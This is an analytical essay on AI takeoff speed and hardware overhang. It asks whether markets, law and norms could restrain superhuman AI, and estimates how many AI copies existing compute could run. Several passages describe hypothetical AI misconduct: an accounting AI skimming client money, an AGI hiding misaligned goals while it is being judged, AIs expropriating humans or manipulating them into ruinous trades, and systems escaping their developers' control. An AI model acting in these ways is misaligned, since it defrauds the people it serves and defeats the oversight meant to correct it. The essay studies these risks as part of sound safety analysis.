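# Hardware Overhang and the Speed of the Transition to Superhuman AI: Would Markets, Law and Social Norms Constrain AI Systems?

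## The question and its terms

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff means the transition from AI with roughly human abilities to AI with far greater ones. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last. Many of them think its length determines whether markets, law and social norms would still constrain AI systems once those systems had surpassed humans. On one view, a gradual takeoff would let AI systems develop within existing institutions and remain within them. On the opposing view, a sudden takeoff would be over before any institution could act, and a hardware overhang (a large stock of computing hardware already available when capable AI software arrives) could make such a takeoff possible. Others expect the institutions to fail to constrain AI systems at either speed.

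Suppose an AI system keeps the books for small companies. In a gradual transition, it is slightly better than the best human accountants and about as good as a dozen rival systems. It has to win clients, sign contracts, pay for its computing time and live for years with the reputation it earns. If it skims money from an account, an auditor using a rival system has a fair chance of finding the gap, and the client can sue. In a fast transition, the same system surpasses every human and every rival within six weeks. In that time no contract has come up for renewal, the auditor's software has fallen far behind, and a lawsuit filed in the first week has not reached a hearing. The system's conduct then depends on the goals it happens to have rather than on fear of losing clients.

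The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, debated this publicly in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention makes the next possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to edit itself could improve far faster than that. Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the main disagreement is about the world just before superintelligent AI exists, and much less about what happens afterwards. He and Yudkowsky debated directly in 2021. If weaker AI systems have already transformed the economy by the time the first superhuman system arrives, that system will have near-equals, but if they have not, it will arrive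 in a world much like the present one and have no close rivals.

### How long is a takeoff?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a "takeoff" and classified possible takeoffs by their duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

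An earlier scheme, from Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), arose from a practical worry about teaching ethics to machines. It describes three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. In the capped scenario, something stops every AGI at a set level, roughly the human one. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them as they do. In a hard takeoff, the rise takes months or less, which leaves little time to correct an error in an AGI's goals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey first released as a technical report in 2013, adopts the scheme but calls a takeoff hard if an AGI gains effective control of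 the world within "a few years or less", because even a few years might be too little time for society to react.

*AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, returns to Bugaj and Goertzel's distinction, in which a soft takeoff takes years or decades and a hard takeoff takes minutes, days or months.

Christiano's test, from 2018, does not time the AI at all. It looks at world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval without precedent.)

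A short calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong discussion, shows how brief a slow takeoff can be on this test. Assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output H plus AI output A, and that A triples every year. Leave H flat for simplicity. The first one-year doubling begins when

H + 3A = 2(H + A), which gives A = H.

So the economy first doubles within a year as AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was H/81, a little over 1% of the human total. Over those four years, total output grew from about 1.01H to 2H, which is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The transition therefore counts as "slow", even though AI's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to three quarters in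 five years.

The verdict is also sensitive to the growth rate of AI output. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when A is only half of H, and total output has grown by only about 50% in the four years before. The transition then counts as "fast" under Christiano's test, even though it takes about the same five years.

| Whose definition | Fast or hard | Slow or soft | Verdict on a five-year transition |
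|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries | Moderate |
| Bugaj and Goertzel | Months or less | Long enough for people to interact with AGIs throughout | Soft |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | A few years or less | Longer than that | Hard, if five years counts as "a few" |
| *AI Takeoff* | Minutes, days or months | Years or decades | Soft |
| Christiano | Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | A complete four-year doubling comes first | Slow if AI output triples yearly, fast if it quadruples |

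Other writers measure the transition differently. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, measures from the point when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted about three years from there to 100%, and significantly superhuman AI within another year. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to time and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI had taken over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. People with the fast view expect unfathomably superhuman AI within months, and soon afterwards technology that would have taken humans centuries.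 Those with the slow view expect an equally strange world, but years later, because AI must first automate the physical work behind its own hardware. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all.

Part of the confusion comes from treating speed and smoothness as the same thing. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates them because a fast takeoff can follow a predictable curve and a slow one can contain surprising breakthroughs. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that Christiano's "slow" often means smooth in practice. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time, since AI systems would be speeding up AI research throughout instead of only near the end.

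For the question of constraint, a better measure than any of these is whether people and institutions can respond while the transition is under way. The transition is gradual if they can and sudden if it ends before they can. This depends on the institution as much as on the AI. A stock exchange can halt trading within minutes, while a legislature may need years to pass a statute, so a five-year transition could be gradual for the exchange and sudden for the legislature. Even a response within minutes can be too slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market, to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines doing harm before a human supervisor could react.

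The speed of a transition can also change partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that looks soft for ten years and then turns hard after a breakthrough in hardware. Automated research could produce the same pattern without any breakthrough, because the steps that still need people limit the overall speed. A project that needs people for half the work can run at most twice as fast as an all-human one, and the limit reaches a hundred times only when their share falls to 1%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come at the end, after years in which institutions may have concluded that they were keeping up.

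### What would do the constraining

"Markets, law and social norms" covers several mechanisms that fail in different ways. Each needs time to operate, a way to detect the offence, an enforcer or group of enforcers stronger than the offender, and something the offender can lose.

In a competitive market, customers punish a bad supplier by leaving. This is quick by institutional standards because no official has to act, but it works only if customers can tell good service from bad, they have an alternative, and the supplier depends on their business. An AI system that could get computing power and materials without selling anything would lose nothing when its customers left.

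Property and contract law lets people and firms deal with strangers whose motives they don't know, since each party can take only what the other agrees to give. Courts enforce this law with the backing of police who are stronger than almost anyone they face. If the police lost that superiority, a stronger party could expropriate others, taking their property by force or by changing the rules that protect it. A subtler problem is detection. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine AGIs that talk people into a long series of bad trades that leave them with almost nothing. Because every trade would be lawful, a court would find no breach of contract.

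Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, while regulation sets rules beforehand and enforces them through inspections. Defendants can lose no more than they own, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harms far larger than that. It does nothing to deter a harm that leaves nobody to sue. Regulation can in principle prevent such harms, but it is the slowest of these mechanisms. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that legislation tends to lag behind technology even at the ordinary pace of change.

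Reputation and social norms also constrain behaviour, because people remember who cheated them or their neighbours and refuse to deal with them. This takes little effort to enforce and covers conduct that no statute mentions. But it works only if the offender expects to need those people again and past good behaviour is a guide to the future. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals could behave impeccably for as long as others were judging it, and might conceal those goals far better than a human could. They add that societies have only limited success in instilling values even in humans, and often back the attempt with incentives and threats of punishment. Such incentives and threats might fail against an AGI that was becoming vastly more powerful than the people using them.

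A longer takeoff directly provides only more time. Detection, enforcement and the prospect of loss depend on the gap in ability between an AI system and whoever monitors it, and a slow takeoff narrows that gap only if other systems of similar ability exist and are willing to monitor that system. In Cotra's account of the fast view, if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, its owner probably has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can override all other actors combined. No one else would then be strong enough to enforce rules against that owner.

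It also matters whether the offender is a company or an AI system. Every mechanism above can already reach the companies that make AI, because they have assets a court can seize and executives it can summon. An AI system has no property of its own to seize. The law constrains it through the company, since a company that fears a lawsuit will train and supervise its AI to avoid one. This works as long as the company is willing and able to control the system. A company could lose control even if the system never rebels. Sotala and Yampolskiy count an AGI as powerful if it merely carries out human decisions in a way that makes the decision-makers reliant on it, for example by doing the countless small tasks that keep a corporation running. The corporation's board would still be answerable in court, but it might no longer be able to order the system stopped. Proof that fines and lost customers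 can discipline an AI company is therefore not enough to prove that they could discipline an AI system.

### The verdict of a survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy's review of proposals for dealing with catastrophic risk from AGI includes a class called "integrate with society". They list it among the responses that society as a whole could make, along with doing nothing, regulating research, merging humans with machines and giving up AGI research. The class includes legal and economic controls, and here they cite Hanson's argument that people have less need to care about what AIs want if the AIs obey the law and respect property. It also includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to foster good values in society at large, so that the AIs growing up in it would be more likely to reflect them.

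They judge the class unfavourably. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever their surroundings, and greater intelligence would not change this, since an AGI can understand another's values and still reject them. Integration therefore needs strong enforcement against the AGIs that do not cooperate. Even a soft takeoff leaves AGIs with great power, so humans and narrow AI tools could not do the enforcing alone. Other AGIs would have to do it, and people must first know how to build AGIs that reliably respect human values. The takeoff must also be soft, because in a hard one a small group of AGIs could take control before any gradual scheme had begun to work.

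On this account, a gradual transition is necessary but far from sufficient for integration to work. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that effort is better spent on designing a safe AGI, because the right design might bring a good outcome even in a hard takeoff, whereas integration needs both a safe design and a soft takeoff. Their list of the most promising proposals included regulation of research but not integration.

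The step about the enforcers is the most open to challenge. Human police officers do not have perfect values, but they have salaries, superiors and colleagues who might report them. If many AI systems of similar strength all gained from a working legal order, they might defend it even if they did not care about humans at all. Hanson's proposal relies on such a shared interest. But that order would protect humans only if its enforcers had some reason to include them, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that AGIs would have any reason to keep humans around once humans held negligible power. Anders Sandberg, whose work they also review, was less dismissive of legal and economic controls. Sandberg thought relying on them alone would be a mistake, but that including them alongside other measures would make a strategy more robust.

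## Hardware overhang: how spare computing power could make the change sudden

Copying a program takes minutes, but building a machine to run the copy can take months or years. How fast the first human-level AI spreads will therefore depend on how much suitable hardware already exists when it first works. With a large overhang, whoever diverted that hardware to the new software would have many AIs almost as soon as they had one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a case in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

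New data centres need land, electricity, chips and permits, so officials can see that growth coming and can delay it. Institutions that might constrain AI systems get much less warning of growth that needs only a new program on machines already running.

### Shulman and Sandberg's two cases

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg worked out the connection between overhang and speed for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. They began with a forecast that several AI researchers had made by extrapolating trends in hardware. As Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, summarise it, processing power greater than the human brain's will become cheap within several decades, human-level AI software will probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist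 before 2060. ("Singularity" is an older word for the transition to superhuman AI.)

Critics usually attack the middle step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, Sandberg leaves that dispute open and works out how fast each side should expect the change to be. The argument assumes only that an AI with more hardware can do more intellectual work, whether by running faster, thinking more deeply or existing in more copies.

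Suppose hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers know how to write the program, or soon work it out, but have to wait for a computer that can run it. The first project will succeed as soon as anyone can afford a large enough computer. That computer will be one of the largest of its day and will have little capacity left for a second copy of the AI. The AI may then help improve AI, but the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build more computers or make them cheaper. Sandberg expected this growth to follow Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power at a given price to double every couple of years.

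Now suppose that software is the bottleneck. Computers pass the power of the human brain and keep improving while researchers still lack the ideas they need to build human-level AI. By the time researchers find the last idea, the hardware is far better than one such AI requires, so developers can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. A long wait makes the surplus very large. If the price of computing halves every two years and the last idea comes 20 years after the first adequate machine, a budget that would once have paid for one copy pays for about a thousand.

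So people who think the software is easy to develop should expect an early and fairly gradual transition. Those who think it is hard should expect a late and sudden one, because spare computing power would build up during the delay. A late but smooth transition therefore looks difficult to defend.

Sandberg gave reasons for taking the software case seriously. Since 1970 computer hardware had improved about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. More hardware did help in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Sandberg blamed the lag on serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. New algorithms are rare, experiments take time to run, and 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

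Sandberg warned that a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would catch most societies unprepared, with little time to make the AIs docile and strong incentives to be first at the expense of safety. He considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to speed up brain emulation, which means running a detailed scan of a human brain as software, in the hope that hardware would be its bottleneck. But if neuroscience were the bottleneck instead, a hardware overhang would build up for emulation too.

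If ten times as many human researchers cannot do ten years' work in one, a million copies of an AI researcher may not manage it either. Faster copies would speed up the thinking, but experiments would take just as long. An overhang would therefore produce many human-level AIs at once, but superhuman ones might not follow soon after. Even if AI research stays slow, a million tireless workers could still disrupt an economy or an army.

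A late but smooth transition is also easier to defend than Sandberg allowed. Hardware could stop improving during the wait. Software could improve in small steps, with each partial success putting more hardware to profitable use, so that little was idle at the end. Abundant hardware also makes crude methods workable, so the first program to succeed may be a wasteful one that needs most of the hardware available. The argument for a sudden change is strongest if a single missing idea separates nearly useless AI from human-level AI.

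### Copies from a training run

Spare computing power can come from hardware now used for other work, from efficiency gains that let the same chips do more, and from the difference between the computation needed to train a model and to run it. The 2010 argument does not account for this last source, which undermines the hardware case.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of training data. Running the trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. The computation used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as much text as the model was trained on. Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to GPT-4, released in 2023. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations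 over 115 days requires about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same machines could produce three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens per second each.

The number of copies of a model that its training hardware can run rises with the scale of training. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to produce each token. The hardware that trained it can therefore run ten times as many copies as the smaller model's hardware could run of the smaller model.

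For a human-level system, the calculation is

copies = C / (r × t),

where C is the computation used in training, r is the computation per second needed to run one copy, and t is the number of seconds each copy runs. Take C as 10³⁰ operations and r as 10¹⁴ operations per second. Both figures fall within the wide ranges in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Dividing C by r gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of running time. So whoever spent as much computation again as the training had used could run some 317 million copies for a year, a workforce equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

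They might not need to spread it over a year. Frontier training runs commonly last about 100 days. Machines that can perform 10³⁰ operations in that time could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, for as long as someone paid for the electricity.

These counts depend on their inputs. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is closer to the report's central estimate, the count falls from 317 million to 32 million. A developer that rents its computers and has spent nearly all its budget on training can't run many copies until it raises more money, though a human-level AI would presumably attract investors. A system that had to keep training while it worked would also use more computation than this formula includes.

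Even so, large errors would not change the conclusion. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware case leaves little room for extra copies because it assumes the obstacle is the computing power needed to run one AI. If the obstacle is instead the computing power needed to train one, the first human-level AI arrives on machines that can run millions of copies of it, so the overhang can be huge even when hardware is the bottleneck.

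### From tokens to workers

Estimating how many copies of an AI could run before it has been built requires guessing its size and how much computing power each copy would need. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, instead started from a model already in service. In October 2025, it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, defining a digital worker as enough AI output to match one human on the tasks that AI can do.

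The first step in the calculation is to find how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first estimate used computing power. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which supply around 10²⁵ operations per day after allowing for the large part of their capacity that goes unused in practice. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate used about four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for outside software that calls the model, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

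The harder step is deciding how many tokens make up a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI's other conversion uses software tasks from METR, which measures how long skilled humans take over tasks and then sets them for AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, so a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens and the total falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining both conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

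An older method divides the available computation by that of the human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations per day would be equivalent to about 116,000 brains, roughly one-sixtieth of the median. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 500-fold, but its own figures don't support that. When two reasonable methods disagree by this much, the headline number deserves little weight on its own.

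It also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and more GPT-5 tokens would not have done the rest of a human job. The figure shows how large a workforce would appear if a model with similar running costs could do whole jobs. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but at most about a hundredth of the world's working population, so these workers would not have caused explosive growth if they were spread across the economy. The leading AI companies had around 10,000 employees between them, so putting all seven million on AI research would add 700 digital workers for each employee. That might start a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware.

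*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates that the whole world could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone. One of its methods divides the revenue of the large AI providers, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of keeping an AI worker busy. It assumes that each worker uses 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million per working day, which is well inside Epoch AI's range. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens would support 6.6 million workers. The two sources therefore roughly agree on how many tokens a worker uses but disagree on the supply. A count based on revenue misses free use, which accounts for much of ChatGPT's traffic.

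Growth since then has probably overtaken both figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI only kept pace, and a workday still took the same number of tokens, 7 million workers would have become about 32 million. Token counts have also risen. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025 and, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. But agents now work for hours on a single request, and some of the extra tokens go to these longer tasks. If an agent uses 10 million tokens in a day's work, 19 trillion tokens cover fewer than two million workers.

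### Efficiency gains

Better software can free up hardware that is already in use. A report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so most of the fall, perhaps a factor of ten, must come from better algorithms, smaller models, more efficient ways of running them and thinner profit margins. If efficiency accounted for all of that tenfold fall, a human-level system that filled an entire fleet of chips at release would need only a tenth of the fleet a year later, and the rest could run more copies.

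The growth in agent capacity suggests a smaller effect. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so everything else contributed a factor of about 1.8. The price and capacity measures probably differ because a price can also fall when a developer replaces a large model with a small one that performs as well, while the capacity figure reflects how well the chips serve a comparable workload.

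Either way, these gains have so far come over months and years, and customers, competitors and officials could follow them as they happened. They would make a transition sudden only if they came much faster, for example if AI researchers found a year's worth of improvements in a few weeks.

### How much hardware could developers divert?

The leading AI developers neither own nor use most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. By then manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, of which 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to go into service, or 12 million if it takes six.

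The simplest measure of the overhang is how much one developer's computing power would grow if it took over all the rest. OpenAI, which has 10% to 15% of the total, would increase its computing power seven- to tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives an estimate for each developer, and the last column below applies the same calculation to all five.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Gain from taking over all 12 to 16 million |
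|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 7 to 9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8 to 10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 10 to 13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 12 to 16 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 20 to 26 times |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one, so whether the share is "less than half" depends on how quickly chips go into service. A breakthrough at a smaller laboratory would have a larger overhang to draw on, at least in proportion to the laboratory's own computing power.

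In practice, no developer could take over all the hardware, because its rivals would keep their own chips. If OpenAI had acquired only the hardware that none of the five was using, its computing power would have grown four- to sevenfold. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it grows seven- to tenfold every 17 to 20 months. Taking over all the hardware would therefore compress about a year and a half of ordinary growth into the time it took to obtain the machines. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the thousandfold surplus in the 20-year example.

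The hardware outside the five developers is already in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the large technology companies rent AI chips to other firms, use them in their own AI laboratories, and run products on them, including the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A few board decisions could therefore redirect much of it. Developers can't always redirect the machines that run their models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to reassign such machines to research.

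Computing power has already been diverted on a large scale once. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for them. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, and the deal required no new chips.

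Factories that could switch to making AI chips are another reserve, though they take longer to use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that this reserve explains much of the AI boom. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily move capacity to AI. The world's AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. The reserve is now running down. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory chip output in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Memory for laptops and phones has already become more expensive.

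### The shortage of 2026

If a large stock of usable chips stood idle, renting one would be cheap, but rents have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that short-notice rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) recorded a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers were paying. Rents for newer chips have risen more steeply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, and reports that even the six-year-old A100 costs more than it did. Those figures came through Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in the AI boom, but the other sources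 also show rents rising.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI expects the shortage to most affect agents that must keep a lot of text in context. For such tasks the limit is often how fast a chip can read its memory, so a count of arithmetic operations will overstate how many agents a fleet of chips can run. Human-level AI would presumably do a lot of this kind of work.

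All this is good evidence that there is no idle stock of chips, but much weaker evidence that there is no stock someone could divert, because the owner of a more valuable program can outbid whoever is using the chips now. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million digital workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip. At $2.74 an hour, a chip costs $66 a day, or about $4.50 per worker. At the bottom of the 90% interval, 400,000 workers, each would cost about $79 a day. A human software engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour costs at least $400 for an eight-hour day. If an AI system could do the engineer's whole job, its developer could pay several times the current rent for chips and still undercut human wages. Few advertising systems or small chatbots would be worth running at that price.

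Existing contracts and competing bidders would slow the developer down. Many chips are under contracts that last a year or more, and SemiAnalysis found that customers with short-notice capacity refused to give it up even after prices had risen. Competitors with similarly capable systems would also bid for chips, raising rents until much of the gain went to the chips' owners. A developer far ahead of its rivals would not face that competition.

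### Which case does the evidence fit?

In late 2026 the industry looks much more like Shulman and Sandberg's hardware case. Developers buy or rent nearly all the computing power they can get. Epoch AI calls the scaling of that power the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier, which suggests that spare hardware is not accumulating while researchers wait for an idea. If human-level AI arrived under these conditions, the supply of new chips would soon limit further growth.

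That limit is looser than it seemed in 2010. Under Moore's law, the computing power available at a given price grows by about 40% a year, but the world's AI capacity grew by 160% in the latest year because companies are also spending far more. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about two million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier. Growth "bounded by new hardware" can therefore still be very fast compared with how quickly courts and legislatures act.

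The leading developers' computing power may not keep quadrupling each year. If the two largest together held 20% of the world's AI computing power and expanded it a third faster than the world total, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

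The same arithmetic partly reverses the 2010 conclusion. As long as AI developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, each year of delay leaves the leading developers with less hardware to take over relative to what they already use. A developer with 10% of the world's computing power can grow tenfold by taking over the rest, but one with 40% can grow only two and a half times. A late transition would then be less sudden in this respect, unless something like a pause held back the software while chip production continued.

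However, a developer doesn't need to divert computing power from other uses when its own models already run on the machines. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving its products to around a billion users, and the company can replace the model on those machines without building or renting anything. If each model is a little better than the last, each replacement is a small step and institutions can adjust between them. But if a new model can do whole jobs that its predecessor could only help with, millions of full substitutes for human workers could be running within the days or weeks it takes to release software.

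## The case that a gradual transition keeps AI within law and trade

If AI improves in small steps, each new generation of systems will enter a society that already has ways of dealing with strangers who have different goals. Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that those ways could cover AI too. That year he asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. Experts at a workshop he attended would accept far more capable machines, as long as the machines had the right values. Hanson preferred the experts' answer but thought it overlooked law, which he considered the main point.

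### Living and retiring among strangers

Hanson imagines someone who has to leave home and choose another country. They would want a place that pays for their skills, sells good things cheaply and has little theft and violence. They would not look for a nation of sickly or stupid people, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of national values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about the demand for their skills but just as much about prices and theft.

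The first choice corresponds to the period when AI systems are not vastly more capable than people. Hanson wants AI systems in that period to be law-abiding enough to settle disputes without force and as capable as possible, because capable neighbours make better trading partners. If they achieve their goals mainly through trade, people have little reason to care what those goals are.

Once AI systems are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell them. Humans would then be like people who retire abroad, living on what they own and needing neighbours who respect property. Hanson's argument depends on the AIs keeping the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, which would give them their own reasons to keep that law working. In an economy that had grown enormously, even a small human share could pay for a comfortable life.

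The claim about the later period has less support. While people are still useful, an AI that robs them loses trading partners and risks punishment. Once people are no longer useful, only the law protects their property, and it has to hold for reasons unrelated to what humans can offer.

Hanson thinks newcomers' values matter, but usually less than peace and productivity. Newcomers who love hiking crowd the trails, while those who share the locals' taste in food bring more of it to the shops. Newcomers might also vote to overturn the law in a democracy, or revolt if they are miserable.

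Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, added that people can check whether someone follows a rule much more easily than whether someone has good values. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but close to impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by society's values. Similarly, an AI's programmer may be confident of the AI's values, but everyone else has to take the programmer's word for them. Grace's argument depends on the speed of the transition. If the first advanced AI is so powerful that nobody except its programmer has any say, its values may matter most, but rules matter more if the rest of humanity keeps some power.

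The philosopher David Chalmers had warned that a powerful AI could bring disaster even if it was merely neutral about human survival. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) that people have the same reasons to fear AIs as to fear foreigners. One is an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense before there were contracts and treaties. Another is that richer newcomers will outbid the locals for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. Different values reduce this competition, since newcomers who prefer mountains won't bid for houses on the coast. The last is the risk of war and theft, which Hanson takes seriously, but he thinks preventing them depends much more on commitments and monitoring of important acts than on similarity or goodwill.

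He also thought that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many people's descendants alive even if their labour lost its value. Modest savings could be enough if an AI economy doubled every few months, as he later forecast. If it doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and $10,000 of savings that kept pace would be worth $160,000 after one year and $2.56 million after two. People without savings would gain nothing this way, and land would become more expensive as its buyers grew richer.

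All this depends on AIs continuing to honour old claims. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which let an older generation save for its later years and pay a younger one to preserve particular loyalties. If courts enforce these contracts consistently, the practice becomes part of general contract law. Later generations, including AIs, would then hesitate to break them for fear that the contracts they rely on themselves would no longer be honoured either. Hanson concedes that this might fail in some scenarios, but he thinks it far more workable than Chalmers' ideal of proving that an AI and all its successors will keep benign values for ever.

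Contracts and property rights protect only what someone owns. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, while subsidising the people already alive who need it. Nobody would have stolen anything, so Hanson's scheme would also need limits on what a majority of AIs could change by vote.

### Many suppliers and a ten-year transition

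Hanson later put more weight on competition. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) describes a future in which AI spreads as earlier technologies did. Many firms sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices, the systems specialise in particular tasks, and they improve no faster than customers can put them to use. Hanson argues that people mostly help and harm one another through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, so AIs that take over these roles will mostly do good or harm through them too. Competition already limits the harm, because a tenant can move out and an army has to reckon with other armies. Humans would also have their own AI advisers.

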